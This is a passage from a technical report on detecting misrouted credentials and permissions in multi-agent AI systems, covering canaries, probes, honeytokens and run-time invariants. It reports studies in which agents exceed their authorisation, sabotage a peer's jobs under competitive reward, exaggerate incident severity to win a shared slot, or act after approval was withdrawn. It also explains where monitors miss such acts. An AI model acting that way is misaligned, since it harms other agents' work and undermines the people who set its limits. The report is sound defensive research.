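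The canary service stopped at least one bad rollout after detecting a log overflow. In another case, an engineer ignored its rejection and released the change, which caused crashes. We can't judge from these examples how well the service would catch an excess permission. Facebook's statistics covered high-impact incidents, so they would not have included an excess permission that nobody noticed.

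Facebook, now Meta, still relies on the method. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), an introduction to a podcast with two of its engineers, mentions canaries, gradual rollouts and health checks, and reports that machine learning has greatly reduced unhelpful alerts. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an undated account by a Meta engineer, describes how the company now chooses what to test. A program called AutoCanary looks up which services read the changed setting, runs the canary spec for each enrolled service and blocks the change if any spec fails. AutoCanary covers more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident.

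Running more specs also produces more false alarms, because a safe change has to pass all of them. In the engineer's hypothetical example, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three specs but only a 23% chance of passing six, mostly because one of the new specs is unreliable. Meta therefore regularly tests each spec with a harmless change to a setting that no service reads, and skips specs that fail too often. If the imaginary company added more health measures to try to catch over-grants, each one would block some safe changes, and the stray credential might not affect any of the measures.

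### Why the edit looks healthy

Google's canary service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day in 2018. In *Canary Analysis Service*, Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe its job as answering the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" Typical checks compare crash rates, shares of failed requests and the amount of data held in memory between the group that has the change and the group that doesn't. The service does not try to establish whether either group is healthy in absolute terms, so it could easily miss a fault that both share. For example, a permission that had been wrong since the first release would not show up as a difference.

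Suppose the imaginary company runs its orchestrator on ten servers and gives one of them the engineer's new routing table. That server does at least as well as the other nine on completed tasks and cost, so the canary passes.

Maurer's *Fail at Scale* describes Facebook's automatic trial as a basic "sanity check" for crashes and other highly visible problems, and Facebook did not expect it to find subtle faults. A blog review of the Facebook paper, *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), raises the possibility of a change that looks harmless in the application under test but harms another application or a service behind it. Google's service can also compare the systems behind a canary. The imaginary company could use this to count refunds paid during summary tasks, which should be zero, but it would learn of the fault only after paying one.

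A short trial may not use the changed setting, and Xu and Legunsen point out that it is hard to tell whether a large-scale test has used it. Ten minutes may be long enough at Facebook's scale, but the imaginary company handles only about 69 tasks in that time. If a tenth of them used the new table, the trial would cover seven tasks and have about a 7% chance of including a refund dispute. With a tenth of traffic, a fallback route that handles one task in 50,000 would be used once every 50 days on average.

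The canary would still limit the damage while it ran, because only about ten disputes a day would carry the stray credential. Once the edit passed, all 100 disputes a day would carry it.

### How many tasks would a canary need?

The calculation changes if the misrouted tasks also fail more often. Suppose 90% of tasks normally succeed, but the summarising agent is less capable and succeeds on only 80% of refund disputes. Disputes make up 1% of tasks, so the new table lowers the overall success rate from 90% to 89.9%.

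The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *p* is the normal success rate and *d* is the fall, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.001, *n* is about 1.4 million. Two groups of that size would take 282 days at 10,000 tasks a day, even if half of all traffic used the new table. If only a tenth used it, as is more typical of a canary, the trial would take more than two years.

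Comparing refund disputes alone would be much faster, because the fall would then be ten points instead of a tenth of a point. The company would need 196 disputes in each group, which would take about four days. But someone would have to know in advance that disputes were worth separating from the rest.

In the original example, the summaries are fine, so *d* is zero. The required sample grows without limit as *d* approaches zero, so no amount of traffic would be enough.

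A program can detect misrouting without relying on the success rate by comparing each task's credential with a record of which agent should hold it. One mismatch is enough to reveal the fault. If 1% of tasks have a mismatch, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 tasks.

| Comparison, with half of traffic on the new table | Sample needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
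| Success of all tasks, if it falls from 90% to 89.9% | 1.4 million tasks per group | 282 days |
| Success of refund disputes, if it falls from 90% to 80% | 196 disputes per group | 4 days |
| Success of either, if it does not fall | No sample is enough | Never |
| Credential against the agent that should hold it | 299 tasks on the new table | 86 minutes |

Google's service lets users supply their own measures, so a company with a similar system could make passing depend on the number of mismatches. The canary release would then catch the stray credential, but only if someone had kept a correct record of who should hold which credentials.

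### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In 2025 Anthropic had a routing fault that at first involved almost the same share of traffic as the imaginary company's. The fault affected the quality of answers and gave no one extra privilege, but it shows how a company that already used canary releases could miss a routing fault for weeks.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to 5 August, when some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or part of one. The wrong servers still answered, but some of their answers were worse.

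At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had much worse service than average, while others noticed nothing.

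The share was far smaller on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished extending it to Bedrock on 18 September.

Users found the problem first, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that the company investigated. Two other faults had begun on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other disrupted the way some models chose their next word. Because the three faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, the reports didn't point to a single cause. In its incident record, *Model output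 quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

Anthropic's normal checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small canary groups. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as admitting that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, making the bad answers harder to find and reproduce.

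Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

The sample-size formula helps explain why a small routing fault is hard to see in an average. Anthropic's account doesn't include a failure rate for the misrouted requests, so suppose they failed ten percentage points more often and that 90% of requests normally succeeded. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a comparison would need about 2.2 million requests in each group to detect the fault. With 16% misrouted, it would need about 5,500. The change on 29 August that made the fault much worse probably also led to its discovery.

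A program that compared each request's length with the type of server that answered it would have had a 95% chance of finding a mismatch within 373 requests, even when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. Anthropic serves millions of users, so this would have taken very little time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a related criticism of the postmortem from Mike Hearn, an outside commenter, who noted an apparent absence of unit tests and thought the planned remedies just relied more on evaluations. Hearn's example was the word-choice bug, but an exact test would have suited the routing fault even better.

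Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening user privacy. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like the routing error. An evaluation that sends requests straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a mistake in the router.

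### What happened after the changes

Users again found the problem in spring 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the one most like a silent configuration fault. Anthropic released it on 26 March to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

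Another of the three, an instruction to keep answers short, had gone through several weeks of internal testing without lowering scores on the evaluations Anthropic ran. Scores later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. Anthropic responded with more extensive evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods (extra time to watch a change before releasing it more widely) for changes that might make the model less capable. These measures should help with faults that lower quality slowly or in unusual sessions, but extra time wouldn't help catch a fault that affected only permissions if the company was watching only quality.

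A routing problem that raised error rates ended much sooner. On 12 and 13 January 2026, mismatched settings on Anthropic's servers caused its software to distribute traffic unevenly and overload some of them. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the disruption at about two hours across two incidents, compared with 30 days for the August 2025 fault. The mismatch may have begun earlier, and two cases can't establish a pattern. But we'd expect this difference if monitoring software responds quickly to failed requests and poorly to misrouted ones.

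The stray credential would be harder to find than either fault. Anthropic's users could at least see that the answers were worse.

### Asking for something the system should refuse

A negative probe is a test request that a system should refuse. If the request succeeds, the requester has too much access. The email about "Project Bunny" served as a negative probe because Copilot should not have been able to read it.

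The imaginary company could run its refund-dispute test on the live system as well as before a release, which would also cover changes that skipped validation. A program would send a made-up dispute from a customer account that the company owns, then request a one-cent refund using whatever credential the orchestrator attached. After the engineer's edit, the payment service would pay the cent instead of refusing, and the program would alert someone. If the program ran every hour, it would find the fault in half an hour on average.

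The program has to try the credential itself instead of waiting to see what the agent does with it, because an agent that leaves the credential alone during the test may still use it the following week. If an agent misuses the credential in 2.7% of disputes, the company would need 110 probes for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would need 2,995.

A refusal doesn't always mean the permissions are right. The payment service might refuse because the test account has closed, or because one cent is below its minimum, and the program would still record a pass every hour. To rule this out, the company could send a matching request that should succeed, such as a one-cent refund through the refund agent. If the payment service refuses both, the probe is broken. Meta applies the same principle in its trials with a setting that no service reads, where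 the right result is known in advance.

Negative probes could also make P-DIFF more useful. It can flag a refund by the summarising agent only if the log already shows that the payment service denied an earlier refund request from that agent. Regular probes would add such denials to the log, as long as each entry included the identity of the agent that made the request.

The main weakness is coverage. Suppose the routing table has 40 rows, the company probes 20 of them every hour, and a mistake is equally likely in any row. The company would find faults in the probed rows after 30 minutes on average. If faults in the other rows lasted 30 days, the overall average would be about 15 days. Running the probes every minute would shorten that average by only about 15 minutes, so writing probes for the remaining rows would help far more.

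Companies may also leave out the rows that most need a probe. People tend to write tests for dangers they have considered, and the engineer who moved the refund disputes wasn't thinking about credentials. A program could generate probes for every row and every tool, but it would have to take the expected answers from a record separate from the routing table.

Probes can do harm, because a probe that finds a fault has carried out a forbidden action. A one-cent refund to the company's own account is harmless, but testing whether an agent can delete customer records requires disposable records. A practice mode that skips the action is safer, but it can only find the fault if it still runs the access check.

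### Credentials that no agent should use

A planted credential is a key that gives access to nothing valuable. The service it appears to belong to reports any attempt to use it. Security teams use such keys mainly to catch intruders and often call them honeytokens or canary tokens, though they are unrelated to canary releases. False alarms should be rare because no agent needs the key for any task.

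This method would not catch the engineer's mistake, because the summarising agent received a real credential rather than the planted one. An intruder who steals a collection of credentials may try them all, but an agent with a misrouted task normally has only the credential that came with it. If an edit attached one of 13 stored credentials at random, and one of the 13 was planted, the chance of attaching the planted one would be about 8%. Even then, the service could raise an alert only after the agent used it.

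Planted credentials are better at exposing faults that give an agent everything at once, as when a Claude Code subagent has no tool list. A developer could add a harmless decoy to the tools available to subagents and leave it out of every subagent's list. Any subagent that started with the decoy would have inherited too much. A program could detect this by checking the subagent's tools at start-up, without waiting for the subagent to use it.

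The company could also use a planted credential to estimate *q*, the chance that a task leads an agent to misuse a permission it should not have. It could give the summarising agent copies of old refund disputes, attach a fake refund credential to each and count how often the agent tried to use it. If the agent summarised 3,000 disputes without an attempt, the company could be 95% confident that *q* was below about one in a thousand for similar disputes. This estimate would help the company decide how urgently to look for real over-grants, but it would have to repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions.

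The alert on a planted credential can fail without anyone noticing, because no alert arrives whether the alert is broken or nobody has used the credential. The company should therefore use the credential on purpose from time to time and confirm that the alert reaches a person.

### Routes that vary from run to run

Both methods are less reliable when a language model chooses the route because, as with tests before release, a passing result shows only where that one request went.

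Suppose the model sends one dispute in 100 to the wrong agent, with the refund credential attached. The company would need 299 probes for a 95% chance of detecting this. At one probe an hour, that would take more than 12 days.

The probes would also have to resemble real disputes. A model might route a short, neat test message correctly every time but send a long complaint about three orders to the wrong agent. Varying the wording, length and customer would help. Each probe should also start a new session. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, a probe that reused a session could keep reaching the same correct server while other users reached the wrong one.

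Real customers already provide this variety, and they send 100 disputes a day. A program that checked the credential on every dispute would reach 299 checks in three days, about four times as fast as the hourly probes.

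## Can invariants checked at run time catch it?

An invariant is a statement about a system that should always be true and that a program can check. Checking the right invariant would catch the stray credential, either when the orchestrator attaches it to the first refund dispute or when the summarising agent first tries to pay a refund. The check needs the identity of the acting agent and a correct record of each agent's job. Someone also has to think of the invariant beforehand, and in Wu's system that step usually failed.

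### The delegation invariant

Kanchi detects violations with a rule that also suits the running example. No agent may take an action that the platform permits, that lies outside the agent's delegation, and that changes something. As a formula, for every action *a*:

¬(permitted(*a*) ∧ ¬delegated(*a*) ∧ changed state(*a*))

In other words, no state-changing action may fall in P but outside D.

Suppose the summarising agent issues a refund with the stray credential. The platform permits the refund because the payment service accepts the credential. The agent's delegation covers only reading the dispute and writing the summary, and the refund moves money. All three conditions hold, so the refund breaks the invariant. The same refund would not break the invariant if the refund agent issued it, because that agent's delegation covers it.

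The third condition excludes reading. That suits Kanchi's experiments, which concern harm to another agent's work. But the rule would have missed the Copilot fault, because reading a confidential email changes nothing. A company worried about exposed data would have to drop the condition and check many more actions.

This invariant detects nothing until an agent acts. A second invariant can be checked earlier, when the orchestrator sends a task. It requires that the attached credential permit only kinds of action that are part of the receiving agent's job. The first dispute after the engineer's edit violates it. The check has to compare kinds of action, not individual customers, because the refund agent's credential works for every customer while its current task concerns only one, so comparing customers would raise an alarm at every legitimate refund.

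| What the program checks | Average time from the edit to the first alarm |
|---|---|
| Actions, identifying the agent by its credential | Never |
| Actions, identifying the agent itself, if one dispute in 1,000 leads to an attempted refund | 10 days |
| The same, if 2.7% of disputes do | 9 hours |
| Credentials, as each task leaves the orchestrator | 14 minutes |

A check that runs before the action also blocks the refund. It nearly eliminates the other two waits, in which someone has to notice a strange refund and then trace it to its cause, because the alarm can include the agent, the credential and the task.

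*Agentproof* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing agent workflows before they run, points out that run-time checks detect a violation only when the faulty path is used. Both invariants share this limit. For the fallback route that handles one task in 50,000, even the credential check would take five days on average to raise an alarm.

### What the check needs

A run-time check first requires a versioned record of delegation, separate from the routing table. Assignments can change hourly, so the check has to use the version in force when the agent acts.

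As with permissions, people would complain about a missing assignment but not about an outdated one, so outdated assignments would tend to build up. Giving every assignment an expiry date should help, because forgetting to renew one would then cause a refusal that people notice.

Each agent also needs its own identity, distinct from the credential it presents. If the payment service treats the credential as the identity, it attributes any refund issued with the refund agent's credential to that agent, whose delegation covers refunds. *Same Action, Different Justification* tested how much a judge can work out from the action alone. It used pairs of runs that ended in the same tool call, where only one run had reached it by an authorised path. Three model judges that received only the tool's name, target and parameters scored near zero on the pairs that depended on delegated scope.

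Many systems don't supply this information. *SudoBench*, a benchmark of authorisation decisions, notes that current agent software such as OpenClaw exposes neither the user's authorisation nor the environment's. Even if the first agent has this information, Yang and colleagues warn that translation, summarising or delegation can lose the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that any check that depends on an agent's history needs trustworthy records of where data came from.

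Finally, the check has to run outside the acting model. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models across 6,864 runs and found that they exceeded their authorisation in 19.2%. They did so more often under ordinary work pressure (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions (17.6%), and extra reasoning did not reliably prevent it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that the model's context may also lack the facts that make an action forbidden. The summarising agent's context, for example, might not include the fact that the company never meant it to pay refunds.

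*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the model's decision from the system's response to it. The experiment took a request from a model that had read a malicious instruction, and submitted the same request with a broad credential and under three kinds of authorisation limited to the task. With the broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the attacked decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. None did under the limited kinds of authorisation.

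Limiting each credential to its task would not make the invariant unnecessary, because the imaginary company would still need a separate record of delegation to set the limits correctly. In that experiment, the researcher supplied the correct limits. If the company's orchestrator took them from the routing table instead, it would give the summarising agent a credential limited to refunding the disputed amount.

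### Two agents and one deadline

Kanchi tested eight models in two simulated workplaces. In one, two agents each prepare a software release on shared machines before a common deadline. Each is responsible for its own pipeline, a series of build and test jobs, but its role also lets it cancel jobs in the other's. In the second, two agents each handle a security incident and compete for a slot they both need. Every agent has a written assignment, and nobody tells it to interfere with its peer.

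The main experiment used the release pipelines and three of the models. It varied whether an agent's reward depended on outdoing its peer, whether the agent's list of possible next actions included ones that affected the peer's pipeline, and whether the agent was told what such an action would achieve. Each model ran 52 episodes in each of the eight conditions, and the tool for interfering was available in every condition.

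| Reward | Action on the peer's pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or competitive | Not listed (four conditions) | 0 in each | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Independent | Listed, payoff not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

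The numbers are episodes, out of 52, in which an agent crossed into its peer's work. The permissions were the same throughout, so the difference between 0 and 52 came from how the environment presented the action. No agent crossed in any of the 624 episodes where the action was unlisted, although GLM-5 returned no text for about 30% of its calls in some of these conditions. In a smaller test with the security incidents, GLM-5 crossed once in ten episodes with the action absent.

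The result suggests that *q*, the chance that a task leads an agent to misuse a stray credential, depends heavily on what the agent reads. An agent may leave a refund tool unused for a long time if nothing in the task mentions it. But a refund dispute names both the action and what it would achieve, so it is more like the conditions that listed an action and stated its payoff. In the one with an independent reward, agents crossed in nine of 156 episodes (5.8%). The comparison is loose because cancelling a peer's job is quite different from paying a customer.

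Zero unauthorised refunds in 624 episodes doesn't show that a stray credential is safe. If the episodes were independent and alike, the true rate could still be almost 0.5%, which at 100 disputes a day would mean an unauthorised refund about every two days.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of their 100 episodes. This is encouraging, but the action was absent in 20 of those episodes, and other models almost never crossed in that condition either. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

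The two models' reasons for refusing also suggest that they might not object to misrouting. About 88% of their refusals mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent, while only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope. An unauthorised refund harms no other agent and pleases the customer, so a model might not raise the more common objection.

### What blocking the crossings achieved

Kanchi then tried two defences in the security workplace, with 40 episodes for each model and defence. One was a short program that refused any action on a resource outside the caller's delegation. The other was a smaller language model that read the delegation record and the proposed action, then allowed or refused the action.

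Without a defence, agents crossed in 3, 27 and 24 of the 40 episodes, depending on the model. With either defence, no crossing got through. The program was certain to achieve this because it refused exactly what the detector counted as a violation. The effect on missed deadlines is more informative. Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5's peer missed a deadline it could have met in 15 episodes, and DeepSeek's did so in 14. With the program, neither missed any, and with the model judge there was one miss in total. The program also needed no model calls, while the judge needed 10 to 30 per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each.

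Blocking actions can thus help agents finish their work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a few small checks on tool arguments and database contents also raised the share of tasks that succeeded, because the actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the data.

Neither of Kanchi's defences detected harm that an agent did through its own permitted actions. An agent could push its peer out of the shared slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Agents did this a few times with the defences in place, and once the peer missed its deadline as a result. The model judge also blocked a specially constructed action that would have helped the peer. It seems to have judged the action by whose resource it named rather than by its effect.

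The same could happen at the imaginary company without a stray credential if the summarising agent wrongly wrote "refund approved" in a summary and the refund agent paid. Both agents would be acting within their jobs, so the delegation invariant would hold at both steps.

Checking results as well as actions would narrow this gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a case in which an approved database update also leaves behind a notification that nobody approved. Their software, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes an action would make and compares them with the approved ones before committing them. In 206 business tasks, it prevented every incorrect change tested and let all the correct runs through. It would catch a refund of the wrong amount, but not a refund the application had approved because of the mistaken summary, since that payment would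 match the approval.

### Why separate approvals do not add up

Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $100 without asking a person. A customer claims $400, and the agent pays it in four refunds of $100. Each payment is within the agent's limit, so a program that checks them one at a time approves all four.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case, in which an agent shared details from a calendar. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. With no guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model never went over the limit, so not every agent has this problem, but a company can't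 assume that its own agents are free of it.

To check an invariant about a sequence of events, a monitor therefore has to remember the earlier ones. For example, the total paid on a claim must stay below the agent's limit, or a person must approve a deletion before it happens. A program can easily check both if it receives every relevant event. But when several agents share the work, a monitor attached to one of them may miss what the others do. If four agents each pay $100 towards the same claim, only a total kept for the claim will show that $400 has been paid.

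Pandey and colleagues also prove that any check on a single run must either miss some violations or raise false alarms. In their example, a scheduling assistant may use the fact that a person is busy at a certain time, but not the reason. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the busy slot is a confidential job interview, everything else is the same, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the assistant broke the rule by letting the reason affect its choice.

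The rule is that if two runs agree on the task and on everything the agent may use, they must also agree on what the agent discloses. A run always agrees with itself, so no single run can break this rule. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including both runs in a pair that breaks the rule. Using a better model in the monitor doesn't help, because the proof holds however the monitor decides.

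The researchers confirmed this with nine language models. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the violating runs, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked them about as rarely as it blocked harmless ones. When the same models received both runs together, eight of the nine recognised the violation 30 times out of 30, and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it 17 times.

A program can check delegation during a run, because whether an agent has acted outside its assignment is a fact about that run alone. But this limit does apply to a misrouted permission to read. Suppose the summarising agent receives a credential that opens private fraud notes, and its summaries become less sympathetic to customers with a note on file. No single summary would prove that the agent had used the notes. A tester could submit the same dispute with and without a note, but would need many pairs to show a pattern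 because a model's wording varies from run to run. Checking the credential before sending the task would be far simpler.

### Authority that ends before the action does

An agent may check that it has approval, work for several minutes and then act after someone has withdrawn it. Yang and colleagues say threat models should track changes in membership, trust and delegated authority during a run. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not properly cover what the agent did. In 12, the product did something the approval had never included. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that the fault occurs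 but not how common it is.

Santos-Grueiro also gave five models tasks in which approval, or a condition it depended on, changed partway through, and instructed the models to make the approved change only if the approval still held.

| Model | Unauthorised completions with no signal | With a notice of the change | With a tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
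| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The three stronger models nearly always stopped when they were notified of the change. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for it. No model can react to a withdrawal that happens after its last check.

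Checking again just before the action still leaves a gap, because someone can withdraw the approval between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro closes this gap by making the check and the write a single step that nothing can interrupt. If one service holds the approvals and another the data, the first issues a single-use, short-lived permit for that exact change. This took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorisation check, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

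The same gap would affect a repair at the imaginary company. Correcting the routing table doesn't recall disputes already sent out, which still carry the refund credential. Checking the current delegation record at the moment of payment would block refunds on those disputes.

A subtler case from the same work closely resembles the stray credential. Approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone issues approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. If a program checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether an approval matches the current version, approval 3 satisfies the first check and approval 4 satisfies the second. The program then makes the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

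After the engineer's edit, the refund credential is valid and the summarising agent has been given the dispute, but nobody approved that combination. Santos-Grueiro requires every fact in a justification to belong to the same approval. The company could apply this rule by issuing each credential for a named agent and type of task, and refusing any other combination. Santos-Grueiro found mixed approvals only in cases constructed for the tests, but it seems easy to produce them by accident with a routing table that has separate columns for agent and credential.

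### Faults that nobody had thought of

A company can check only the invariants that somebody has written. To see how much this matters, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in the personal assistant's records. By the end of the study, the system had 90 invariants, made up of 827 checks that ran daily. For each incident, Wu asked whether the existing checks could have caught it and whether those added afterwards would stop it from happening again.

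| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the existing checks have fully prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Could they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Do the later checks block the same kind of fault, at least in large part? | 13 of 15 |
| Was it missed because nobody had thought of that kind of fault? | 12 of 15 |

Wu included only silent incidents, so the zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it looks. The 12 incidents where more checks of the existing kinds would not have helped are stronger evidence. Wu concludes that such checks are good for stopping old faults from returning but poor for predicting new ones. The figure of 13 depends on the judgement of Wu and the AI model that helped run the system, and each of those checks was written with the incident in mind.

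Privilege misrouting is simple to describe, so a company can write the delegation invariant before its first incident. It would be less prepared for a variant that nobody has described yet.

In Wu's experience, writing a lesson down wasn't enough to keep a mistake from recurring. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight others. When Wu turned a lesson into a scan of the whole code base, the mistake had no recorded recurrences, though the study lasted only eight weeks. The imaginary company would likewise do better to check every row of the routing table than to correct only the one that failed.

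Wu also looked for unknown weaknesses by deliberately damaging the system in 16 ways. Ten of these reproduced known incidents, and six tested suspected blind spots. The checks did not catch all 16 on the first run, but they did after Wu added more checks.

### Checks that ran nothing

For months, 67 of Wu's checks did nothing. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program ran the empty field without an error and recorded a pass. The 67 checks belonged to 21 invariants, so almost a quarter of the final 90 had at least one check that could not fail.

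A report that every invariant holds looks the same whether or not the checks work. Wu found the broken checks only by breaking the system on purpose. While adding a new invariant, Wu introduced the fault it was meant to detect, and the check passed anyway. For every new check, Wu now requires introducing the violation, confirming that the alarm goes off, and undoing the change. The same practice exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

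The imaginary company could test its credential check by putting the refund credential in the summarising agent's row in a copy of the system. This would show that the check's logic works, but not that the check is running on live tasks. To test that, the company could send a marked test task through the live orchestrator with a planted credential that the records list as able to pay refunds. The company would have to repeat this test because a later update could disable the check.

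### Invariants learned from past behaviour

A program can also learn invariants by watching a system, so that nobody has to think of them. An early example is CODE, a tool that Microsoft researchers published in 2011. *Context-based Online Configuration-Error Detection* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues) applied it to the Windows Registry, the central store of Windows settings.

CODE looks for sequences of Registry accesses that always occur in the same order. If event *d* always follows *a*, *b* and *c*, it adopts the rule *abc* → *d* and warns when something else follows. For example, Windows checks for updates by reading the same 45 settings in the same order. On one computer, removing an unwanted program had created a setting that turned automatic updates off. Windows normally found no such setting at the 28th step, but now it found one and stopped there. A user would hardly notice that updates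 had stopped, but CODE detected the broken sequence.

The tool caught all 20 user-reported errors that the researchers reproduced. When they deleted 387 frequently used Registry keys one at a time, it detected 374 of the deletions (96.6%). It raised about one false alarm every four days per desktop and one every 17 days per server. A simpler tool that flagged any unfamiliar value in a commonly used setting raised 154 false alarms a day per desktop.

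Learned rules describe what a system usually does, which may not be what it should do. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that CODE may miss errors present since installation, a weakness it shares with tools that infer access policies from logs. They suggest comparing the computer with a correctly configured one, but a company with a single orchestrator may have nothing to compare it with.

CODE also keeps learning, and after a large update to Microsoft Office it adopted the new patterns as rules within about a day. This avoids many false alarms but could also turn a lasting fault into a rule.

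Suppose the imaginary company used a similar tool on its orchestrator and had trained it before the engineer's edit. The first dispute to reach the summarising agent would break a learned rule and trigger a warning, but the warning would probably be about the change of agent, which the engineer intended. When several warnings occur within a second, CODE reports only the first, on the assumption that the rest have the same cause. A second warning, about the credential, might therefore never reach anyone.

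If the tool had started learning after the edit, it would give no warning. By default, CODE needs to observe a sequence five times before the sequence can become a rule, and the refund disputes would provide five examples in a little over an hour. If someone later corrected the routing table, the tool could report the correction as an error.
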